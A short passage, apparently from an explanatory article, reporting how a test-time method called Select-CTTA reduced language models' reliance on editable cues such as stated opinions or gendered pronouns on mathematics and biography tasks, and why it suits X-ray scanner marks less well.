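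Select-CTTA was the best or nearly the best version of the method on the mathematics and biography tasks, which were tested with six language models. It also did better than methods that only recalibrate a model's predictions at test time. It often came close to models that Matton and colleagues had fine-tuned on data with an uninformative cue, without needing labels or access to the model's weights.

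The method suits cues that someone can name and edit cleanly, such as a stated opinion or a gendered pronoun. It is harder to apply to a hospital's influence on an X-ray, because nobody has a complete list of the marks a scanner leaves, and removing them might also alter signs of disease.
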